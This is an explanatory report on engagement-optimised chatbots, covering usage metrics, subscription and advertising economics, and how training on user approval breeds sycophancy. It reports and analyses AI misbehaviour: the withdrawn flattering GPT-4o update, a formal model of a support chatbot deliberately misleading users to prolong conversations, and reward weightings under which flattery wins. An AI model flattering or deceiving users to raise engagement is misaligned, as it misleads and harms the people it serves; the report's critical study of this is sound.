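# Engagement-optimised AI products: why they are made human-like, and how they shift users' opinions

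## What is an engagement-optimised AI product, and what makes one human-like?

An engagement-optimised AI product is a chatbot, companion app or similar system whose maker uses engagement metrics, such as daily users, return rate and conversation length, to decide how it should behave. A company can try two versions on its users and keep the one that people come back to. It can also train the model on users' reactions, so that it becomes more likely to give the kind of reply that earned approval before. Products can be engagement-optimised to different degrees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "usage patterns" among the things the company looks at before a release, alongside tests of mathematics, safety and much else, so its product ChatGPT fits the definition without being an extreme case.

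If people tend to return to a product that is warm and takes their side, a company that selects for return visits may end up with such a product even if nobody there set out to build one. Whether it also changes its users' opinions is a separate, empirical question.

### The products and their reach

General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, handle whatever the user asks for, from tax advice to poems. Companion apps, such as Replika, give the user a lasting character to talk to as a friend, partner or confidant, and the conversation itself is the product. Personal agents use the user's own accounts to do errands, such as reading and sending email, making bookings and buying things.

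General assistants reach a very large number of people. At a press briefing in early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). OpenAI says most of the rest use a free tier partly funded by advertising. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two totals are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in a monthly count but appears in a weekly count only about one week in four.

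The line between assistant and companion is blurry, because people also bring their private lives to general assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. It found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, 1.9% is roughly 50 million messages a day. The true share may be higher, because the sample left out under-18s and deleted conversations, and because a classifier that sorts by topic would label a chat about recipes as cooking even if the person was chatting out of loneliness.

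### What the metrics count, and what they miss

A weekly user is someone who used a product at least once in a week. For the regional comparisons in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), one message in the preceding seven days was enough, so a person who asked a single question counts the same as a person who talked late into every night. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that, according to a footnote in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, the count is of login credentials and, for visitors who do not log in, browser cookies. Someone who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop without an account, can therefore appear twice.

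The number of daily users is a better sign of habit, especially when compared with the number of monthly users. If an app has 1 billion monthly users and 200 million on an average day, the average monthly user opens it on about six days in thirty. In July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini had 950 million monthly users and that its daily users had tripled in a year, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). The ratio of daily to monthly users doesn't show whether a habit is good or bad for the person who has it.

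Retention is the share of users who are still using, or paying for, a product after a given time. If 100 people sign up in January and 40 of them still send messages in July, six-month retention is 40%. Retention doesn't measure why they stayed, which might be usefulness, routine, or a bond with the product. Other figures are easy to mistake for retention. OpenAI reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. This figure measures growth in message volume, not the share of people who left, and it excludes accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days.

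Conversation length, in messages or minutes, may be the most ambiguous of these measures. A long conversation can mean that the user was absorbed or that their problem was still unsolved, and a very good answer can end a conversation after one exchange. OpenAI has nonetheless cited total time spent, four times that of the next largest AI app, as a sign of momentum.

Another measure is the thumbs-up rate, the share of rated replies that users approved. It covers only users who choose to rate a reply, and they usually do so within moments, before trying the advice. OpenAI considers this feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but concedes that it "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

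Companies care about these numbers partly because they can lead indirectly to revenue. In a December 2026 memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

### How a company makes and releases a chatbot

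A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it written by people. The model comes to give "loss" a high probability after "I'm so sorry for your", for example, because that is how people write. Chatterji and colleagues explain that the model at this stage only predicts the next token and has narrow uses.

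Post-training turns the predictor into a model that answers prompts. OpenAI describes two steps in its own post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good replies written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Separate reward signals may measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. To include human preferences, companies often have people choose between pairs of replies, then train a second model to predict their choices. That model then scores far more replies than staff could read.

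The balance between signals matters as much as the signals. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × (correctness) + w₂ × (user approval)

In an invented example, a blunt reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the blunt reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody has written an instruction to flatter.

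Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI runs it through test questions and safety evaluations. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The last step is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This test can miss problems it doesn't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

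An AI product can keep changing after its release. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The company can also change the model's behaviour overnight by editing the system prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with every message. An experiment on "ChatGPT" therefore tests whichever version was running at the time.

### Human-like behaviour

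Anthropomorphism is people's tendency to see human qualities in things that are not human. It is much older than computers, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few scripted replies, was enough to trigger it. Human-like expression, by contrast, is wording, voice or behaviour in the product that suggests a person.

Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) catalogued AI's human-like behaviours in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*. They drew 1,000 random ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, and another 1,000 that contained words such as "I", "you" and "we". They also gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o, 100 prompts written to draw out human-like answers. Two researchers coded the replies and identified 17 behaviours in five categories.

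| Category | Behaviours | Example from a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating inner experience | Reasoning and judgement; references to thought processes; embodiment; moral reasoning | "I think the prompt…" |
| Social relational framing | Connection-building; conversational tactics; etiquette and boundaries | "I apologize for the confusion" |
| Autonomy and agency | Decision-making; intention and motivation; claims of rights or autonomy | "Alright, I need to approach this with care" |
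| Identity and framing | Awareness; distinctive personal elements; service framing; self-reference | "I also have my own style of interpretation." |
| Emotion and affect | Enthusiasm; empathy; emotional framing of the exchange | "Glad you enjoyed it!" |

These categories are broad. "I see", at the start of a reply about website security, counts as embodiment because it mentions sight. "As an AI language model, I cannot…" counts as a claim of autonomy, so even a sentence that denies being human can be classed as human-like. Because the researchers chose half of the WildChat replies for their pronouns and wrote the prompts to provoke human-like behaviour, the catalogue shows which behaviours occur in these older models but not how often. It is more informative about the circumstances in which they occur. Role-play prompts were especially effective at bypassing the standard disclaimers, technical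 questions mostly brought out boundary-setting language, and emotional ones brought out empathy. Disclaimers and human-like phrasing also appeared in the same interactions.

Karami and colleagues think that some human-like behaviour is designed and some is emergent. Politeness, empathy and offers of service look like deliberate choices to improve the user's experience. The vivid accounts of inner life (one reply likened understanding to "a light turning on in a dark room") could be a by-product of training on human text. This reading is reasonable, but it cannot be confirmed or ruled out from finished replies alone. A test would compare the same model before and after post-training, which the study did not do. Some behaviour may also be neither clearly designed nor clearly emergent. If users give more thumbs-up to warm replies and the thumbs-up is a reward signal, warmth will increase even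 though no designer specified it and the training text did not require it.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A human-like manner often occurs alongside sycophancy, relationship-seeking behaviour and deliberate persuasion. Suppose a user writes, "I think my town should ban cars from the centre." Each invented reply below shows one of these four with as little of the others as possible.

| Term | Meaning | Sample reply |
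|---|---|---|
| Human-like manner | Wording that suggests a person | "Hmm, I go back and forth on that one." |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant | "Correct. Your plan has no weaknesses." |
| Relationship-seeking behaviour | Human-like expression aimed at building a bond | "I was hoping you'd be back! Tell me tomorrow how the meeting went?" |
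| Deliberate persuasion | An attempt to move the user towards a position chosen in advance | "A toll would be better: it thins the traffic and still lets the plumber in." |

A sycophantic reply can sound robotic, and a warm reply can disagree flatly ("Oh, I'd hate that for the market traders. I think you're wrong."). Published work does not always separate sycophancy from human-likeness; Karami and colleagues, for instance, mention sycophancy as one of the harms of human-like design. Sycophancy also covers more than compliments, and OpenAI's description of the April 2025 update includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

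Two of the four are impossible to identify from the words alone. Praise is sycophantic only if the plan does not deserve it. The line about the toll is ordinary advice if the model would have offered it to anyone, and deliberate persuasion if an operator instructed the system to promote tolls. Attachment is in the user. It is a person's bond with an AI, which researchers measure by asking, for instance, how sad the person feels when conversations end. Relationship-seeking behaviour may produce attachment, but people can also grow attached to a product that does not behave this way.

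### Opinion shift and how to measure it

An opinion shift is a measured change in what a person believes, favours or feels sure of. The standard way to find out whether a chatbot causes one is a randomised experiment. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that their town should ban cars from the centre. A computer then assigns 500 of them at random to discuss the ban with a chatbot. The other 500, the control group, chat with it about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. If the first group's average goes from 50 to 58 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the estimated effect is

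(58 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 6 percentage points.

A percentage point here is one step on the scale. Elsewhere it is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 46% is six percentage points. The control group's change is subtracted because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk politics with a chatbot may differ from those who don't, and a survey of existing users cannot separate that difference from the chatbot's influence. Chance still affects the result. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, groups of this size leave a margin of about three points either way, so a six-point result is probably real, but a two-point result could easily be noise.

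What the six points measure depends on the control group. If that group had an unrelated chat, they measure the effect of the whole conversation, whereas if it talked to a chatbot that made the same arguments in a flat tone, they would measure the effect of manner alone. To separate manner from agreement, researchers need four groups: warm and agreeing, warm and neutral, flat and agreeing, and flat and neutral. Averages can also hide changes in opinion. If a chatbot makes supporters of the ban ten points more favourable and an equal number of opponents ten points more hostile, the average shift is zero. For that reason, some researchers also record how certain participants are of their views, or whether they moved further in the direction they already leaned. A second survey weeks later tests whether any of the changes lasted.

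A company's A/B test has the same design, with random assignment and a comparison between versions, but it measures different outcomes. OpenAI lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the outcomes for its own tests. An opinion shift of any size could occur without showing up in any of these measures.

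## When does a company earn more from longer or more frequent conversations?

How a company makes money largely determines which of these measures it tries to raise. A subscriber on a flat plan pays the same for ten messages a month as for a thousand. An advertiser pays when someone sees or clicks an ad. In both cases every reply uses computing power, so an extra message costs the company money before it earns any.

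By a crude estimate, each ChatGPT message costs OpenAI about one cent. The company spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The one-cent figure comes from dividing that spending by 2.6 billion messages a day, the volume Chatterji and colleagues reported for June 2025. An ordinary chat message probably costs less, because the spending also covers training new models and serving business customers, but one cent is close enough for the examples that follow.

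### Subscriptions

Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and a constant share r of subscribers renews each month. Everyone pays in the first month, a share r pays in the second, r² in the third, and so on. The expected number of monthly payments is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

If 80% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays for five months, or $100 at $20 a month. If 85% renew, the average rises to 6.67 months, or about $133. Five percentage points of retention raise revenue per customer by a third. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, seems to prioritise retention. When asked to divide 100 points among all possible metrics, he put them all on long-term retention, according to the podcast-summary site Stellar Moments.

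Some subscribers are more likely to renew than others, so the loyal ones are worth even more than the formula suggests. If half renew at a monthly rate of 0.7 and half at 0.9, the average in the first month is still 0.8, but the two halves stay for 3.3 and 10 months on average. Three quarters of the revenue comes from the more loyal half.

Longer conversations can reduce what a company earns from a subscriber, even when they improve retention. At one cent a message, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages a month costs $6 to serve and leaves $14, or $70 over an average stay of five months. If a chattier version doubles the messages to 1,200 and raises monthly retention from 0.80 to 0.85, the average stay rises to 6.67 months, but the monthly margin falls to $8 and the total to $53. Retention would have to reach about 0.89 for the chattier version to match the original $70.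 A version that raised retention to 0.85 without any extra messages would bring in $93.

A flat subscription thus gives a company a reason to make a product that people would miss if they cancelled, and to avoid padding. A friendly manner may serve the first purpose, and a warm sentence costs little more to produce than a cold one.

### Companion apps: extras, limits and credits

Companion apps often sell extras on top of basic conversation. Replika, for example, has let people chat for free while charging for a romantic relationship setting and voice calls. Revenue from these extras depends more on attachment than revenue from a general assistant's plan does, because the customer is paying for a closer relationship with a character. A character is also hard to move to a rival app. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) write in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* that when Replika removed explicit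 content, users who felt they had found a "soulmate" likened the change to a "lobotomy".

A message limit can make longer free conversations profitable. For example, a free app might stop the conversation after 30 messages a day, which cost 30 cents to serve, and offer a $20 plan. If 2% of people subscribe the first time they hit the limit, and a subscriber is worth $70, the first time someone hits the limit is worth $1.40 on average. The company therefore benefits from a more absorbing conversation up to the thirtieth message. Once the person has subscribed, each further message is a cost again. The offer presumably works best when the person least wants to stop, so the company has a reason to care how absorbing the conversation is just before the limit.

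Credits, which users buy in packs and spend message by message, have no such turning point. If a credit sells for five cents and a reply costs the company one cent, the company gains four cents each time the user sends a message. This arrangement rewards longer conversations more directly than the others.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI adopted advertising reluctantly. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Company projections obtained by the news site The Information later showed a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

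On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on American users of the free tier and of Go, an $8-a-month plan. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's principles. Ads would support its mission and would not influence answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn personalisation off. The last principle, headed "Long-term value", includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Labelled ads would appear below answers. OpenAI would not show them to anyone it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

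OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test, begun on 9 February, that matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. People on the free tier can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, which comes close to exchanging messages for ad views.

ChatGPT's advertising business then grew fast. Its annualised run rate, which scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. It reached $1 billion by 31 August, when the ads were running in more than 40 countries, as OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A $1 billion run rate means about $83 million a month, as Rijo (2026) explained in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. By 21 October, the ads were running in 89 countries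 and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The lower figure is the safer guide to an ordinary month. Both are under a tenth of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI projects as its total revenue for 2026, so subscriptions and business customers still bring in far more.

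In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, The Daily Upside reported. Monthly ad revenue didn't reach $83 million until August and rose to about $167 million before the holidays, so the year's total can hardly exceed $1.3 billion. OpenAI can close a gap like that by charging more for ads, showing more ads per conversation, or increasing the number of conversations.

### When an extra message pays for itself

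With advertising, an additional message is profitable when

a × v > c,

where a is the share of messages that carry an ad, v is the revenue from each ad shown, and c is the cost of a reply. Advertisers reportedly paid $60 per thousand views at first, and the price later fell to between $15 and $40, according to The Keyword. At $25 per thousand, one view brings in 2.5 cents, well above a reply's cost of one cent. If only one message in five carries an ad, however, the average message earns half a cent and loses half a cent.

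The company-wide average looks lower still. An ad revenue run rate of $3 billion is about $8.2 million a day, or 0.3 cents for each of 2.6 billion messages. The number of messages has probably grown since mid-2025, which would lower the average further. On these rough numbers, ads do not yet cover the cost of the average message. But the average includes subscribers who see no ads, so ads earn more than 0.3 cents per message from free users. If replies keep getting cheaper, free users' messages could become profitable without more ads.

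How much an extra message earns also depends on its subject. OpenAI says that in most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. A conversation about running shoes can earn money that way. A long conversation about a divorce mostly can't, and if it turns to the user's mental health, OpenAI's rules keep ads away from it. This weakens the argument that advertising makes a company want longer intimate conversations.

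Longer or more frequent conversations can still earn a company money indirectly, through advertising. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about everything will also ask it about shoes, and their past chats help determine which ad they see. Olof-Ors and Smit argue that a human-like manner helps companies that profit from personal data, because people give more reliable information to something they treat as a social partner. Their argument is conceptual and uses no new data, but the commercial logic is sound wherever a company uses conversations to target ads.

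Meta is the clearest example. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December, in most countries, it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A chat can therefore earn Meta money without containing an ad, and users who chat more are easier to target. Someone who mentions a hiking trip to the assistant, for example, may see an ad for boots on Instagram the next day.

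Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026), though it does sell ads in its AI-written search answers. Anthropic made a much stronger statement on 4 February, committing to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising, according to Rijo. That commitment removes only one of the incentives, since Anthropic also sells subscriptions and gains when people renew them.

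### Hitzig's resignation and the meaning of a return visit

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI after two years, on the day the ad test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, which DT Next republished. Hitzig accepts that AI is expensive and that ads can keep it available to people who cannot pay, and she does not attack advertising as such.

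Hitzig argues that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She thinks advertising built on this record could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later versions might not, because the business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually gave up those commitments under pressure from an advertising model.

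Hitzig also suggested that the erosion may have begun, citing reports that OpenAI already optimised for daily active users, "likely" by encouraging the model to flatter. Her argument depends heavily on that inference about flattery, but the essay offers no document or experiment to support it.

OpenAI had defended its interest in return visits six months earlier, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it cared less about how much time people spent than about whether they did what they came to do. It also tracked how regularly they came back, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. On this view, the company's interests match the user's, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. The same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

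Hitzig and OpenAI agree that return visits are worth money, but disagree about what brings people back. Visit counts and retention figures don't show why people return. An informative test would make the model less flattering while keeping its answers equally accurate, then measure whether people came back less often and whether they got less done. OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but published no results with the post.

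The promise about time spent also doesn't cover how often people visit. Ad revenue depends on how many ads people see and act on, and ten short visits may offer more chances to show an ad than one long visit. A company could therefore keep the promise and still optimise for habitual use. Gizmodo noted more bluntly that the statement isn't binding.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also noted that users have no access to the training process, so they cannot check whether it has tilted answers towards a product. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These findings are mildly reassuring about whether ads annoy users, but they are little help in detecting hidden influence, because people who don't notice an influence have no reason to report lower trust. Experiments on sponsored recommendations can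 test for hidden influence directly.

### A model of ads against subscriptions

Hitzig fears that ad revenue will take priority over the user's interest whenever the two conflict. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) worked out when even a company that cares only about money should put the user's interest first.

In this model, a person without a subscription sends a query, and the company chooses a reply with or without an ad. The person then either reads the reply or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival chatbot. An ad that the person reads earns money immediately but adds to their total exposure to ads, which makes them more likely to leave for good. An ad-free reply earns nothing immediately but adds to the person's accumulated good experience, which makes them more likely to stay. Once that experience passes a threshold, they subscribe. Exposure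 to ads lowers the threshold because avoiding ads is one reason to subscribe.

The best policy is a cutoff. In simplified notation, the company should show an ad only if

P × R > β × (F_free − F_ad).

P is the chance that the person reads the reply with the ad, and R is the ad revenue if they do. F_free and F_ad are the expected future revenue from that person after a reply without the ad and after a reply with it, and β is a number below 1 that discounts future revenue. Computing costs cancel out because they are the same for both replies.

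The numbers in this example are invented, and β is close to 1. If P is 0.9 and R is three cents, the ad is worth 2.7 cents now. If leaving it out raises the person's chance of eventually subscribing by 0.05 percentage points, and a subscriber is worth $70, the expected gain is 3.5 cents, so the company should leave the ad out. If the chance rises by only 0.02 points, the gain is 1.4 cents and the ad should run. A purely commercial company would therefore show ads to people who will never subscribe and withhold them from people who might.

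When a company has rivals, ad-free replies are the better choice in more cases, because an annoyed user can easily leave. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, ad-heavy policies earned more at first, but then lost users and slowed the growth of subscriptions. Switching to ad-free replies later did not fully repair the damage.

These results assume that ads drive people away, which the model does not test. If users hardly mind ads, as the low dismissal rates in OpenAI's pilot might suggest, the cutoff moves towards more ads. The basic version also assumes that subscribers never leave, whereas at a monthly retention of 0.80 they stay five months on average. The main argument still holds in an appendix where subscribers can leave, but each subscriber is then worth less.

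More importantly for human-like products, the company in this model chooses only whether to attach an ad, not how to word the reply. If it could also choose the wording, then by the same reasoning it would favour whatever wording built up good experience fastest. Because users could leave for a competitor at any moment, the company would then have a reason both to limit ads and to avoid telling users anything unwelcome.

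### A model of a chatbot that misleads to keep people talking

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models what the chatbot says using Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how a sender can influence a rational listener. The sender commits in advance to a rule for which message to send in which circumstances. The listener knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from each message.

The user of an emotional-support chatbot is either in a bad state and needs support, or in a good state. The chatbot has perfect information about the state, while the user knows only the probability p of the bad state. The chatbot sends the message "bad" or "good", and the user then keeps talking or stops. The developer's payoff is 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 otherwise. The user gets 1 − x for talking in the bad state, x for stopping in the good state, and 0 for either mistake. So the user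 keeps talking only if the probability of the bad state, given the message, is at least x.

Let p = 0.3 and x = 0.5. Without a message the user always stops, because 0.3 is below 0.5. The developer does best with a chatbot that always sends "bad" in the bad state and sometimes sends it in the good state too. Each false message makes "bad" less believable, so the share q of good-state users who receive it can rise only until the user's belief falls to x:

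p / (p + (1 − p)q) = x, which gives q = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − x) / x) = (0.3 / 0.7) × 1 ≈ 0.43.

Out of 100 users, 30 are in the bad state and receive a true message saying "bad". Of the other 70, 30 receive the same message, but for them it is false. The message is therefore true for half of the 60 people who read it, which is just enough to keep all 60 talking.

| Chatbot's policy | Share who keep talking | User's expected payoff |
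|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always truthful | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Best for engagement | 0.6 | 0.35 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception raises engagement without making users worse off, but this is true only compared with having no chatbot. They count zero engagement for a truthful chatbot, although under their own decision rule the 30 users it truthfully tells "bad" would keep talking. Compared with that truthful chatbot, the misleading one doubles engagement and lowers the user's payoff from 0.50 to 0.35, which is what users would get with no chatbot.

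The users in this model are also unusually well protected, because they know exactly how often the chatbot misleads them. If they instead took every message at face value, the developer's best policy would be to send "bad" to everyone. All of them would keep talking, and their expected payoff would drop to 0.15, less than half of what they would have with no chatbot.

Users' self-knowledge, by contrast, lowers engagement. If users judge their own state correctly 80% of the time, and the chatbot has to convince even those who feel fine, it can send the false message to only about 11% of people in the good state. Engagement then falls from 0.6 to about 0.38. The paper's engagement formula gives 0.15 here, which must be an error, since even an honest chatbot would reach 0.3.

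Other assumptions also favour deception: messages cost nothing, there is only one encounter, and the developer's payoff doesn't depend on whether the user comes back. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that users may lose trust over time if they discover the pattern. This could be expensive for a company that depends on renewals. In the subscription example above, a fall in monthly retention from 0.85 to 0.80 cost $33 per customer. The model also doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the misleading policy. The false message in the model is that someone who is fine needs support, which is close to the opposite of flattery. The model therefore gives a reason why a company paid by engagement might mislead its users, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would be warm or agreeable.

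### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In both models, users who keep coming back are valuable. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, had many such users, but its maker, Character Technologies, still filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. This is a form of American bankruptcy in which a company can keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the court papers as describing "a large and engaged user base" built up over four years. According to the papers, AI entertainment is costly to develop and grow, and the company could not generate enough cash to continue in its present form.

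At one cent a message, a free user who sends 100 messages a day costs a company $365 a year. A million such users would produce superb engagement figures but cost $365 million a year. Character.AI's cost per message may well have been lower, but heavy use by people who pay little loses money at any positive cost unless ads or later subscriptions make up for it. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company had tried to get more out of its product and was still burning cash.

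A single bankruptcy is too little evidence for the claim in Koebler's title, particularly this one, because the company's filing also cites potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators. Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The case shows that devoted users are not enough to make a company profitable, but not how Character.AI would have fared without the lawsuits. If the families are right, some of the legal costs came from the same intense use that produced the company's good engagement figures.

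## How does training on users' approval change what a model says?

If a model's reward includes user approval, training starts to favour flattery once approval is weighted heavily enough. A small calculation gives the threshold.

### The weight at which flattery wins

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. A critical reply that points out the flaw scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering reply that skips it scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the remaining 1 − w, the total rewards are

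critical: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal at w = 1/3. Once approval carries more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering reply.

The threshold, the weight on approval above which the flattering reply scores higher overall, depends on how well the company measures quality. Here the critical reply scores 0.2 higher on quality and 0.4 lower on approval, so the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If the flaw is subtle and graders notice only half of the quality difference, the threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or one fifth. A flattering reply can therefore score higher on hard questions even if the weights stay the same.

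How far the model moves depends on how hard the company trains it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually raises the reward while penalising departures from the starting model. In the ideal case, with only these two replies, training multiplies the odds of flattery by

e^(β × (flattering reward − critical reward)),

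where β is the strength of the training. If the starting model flatters 30% of the time, β is 10 and approval has half the weight, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.65. The odds then rise by a factor of 2.7, and the model flatters 54% of the time. With a weight of only 0.2 on approval, the same training cuts flattery to 16%. A model that never flattered would stay at zero, because this process amplifies existing behaviour and doesn't invent any.

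### Choosing among finished versions

A/B testing can have the same effect with no change in training. If user ratings carry more than a third of the weight in a release decision, the flattering version wins for the same reason as before. Suppose 30% of the versions a team builds are more flattering, and test users always rate those higher. If the team tests four versions and releases the best-rated one, it will release a flattering version 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Each winner may then become the starting point for the next round.

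A company can also select among replies to a single message. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, tried this on its users in 2023 (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, a second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The scoring model had learned from records of what earlier users did. Its simplest version treated a reply as engaging if the user answered it.

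The best version made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate 30-day test, the researchers tried three scoring models, each on its own group of new users, and compared them with no selection.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
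| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would have come back on day 30 anyway, the best-scoring model would raise that to about 13. The target that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, and the difference is larger than the margins of error (about 4.5 points), so conversation length was a poor guide to whether people would return.

Avoiding bad replies may have mattered more than finding excellent ones. Using a scoring model to select for at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, while selecting for four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues didn't analyse how the wording of the replies changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection made the chatbot more flattering. Their paper still contains unfilled placeholders such as "X%", which is a reason to treat the smaller results with caution.

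### Training on reactions from real users

Meta went further and changed the model itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant on heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. (OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update used a similar thumbs-up signal.) They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested each of the three versions on at least a million prompts from real users.

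The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained with no weight on them, and the aggressive version received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16% respectively. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

In the aggressive version, the share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word to people who were still talking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so training on approval can work against longer conversations. The training made this model's manner warmer, but the team didn't test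 whether the model agreed more often with users who were wrong.

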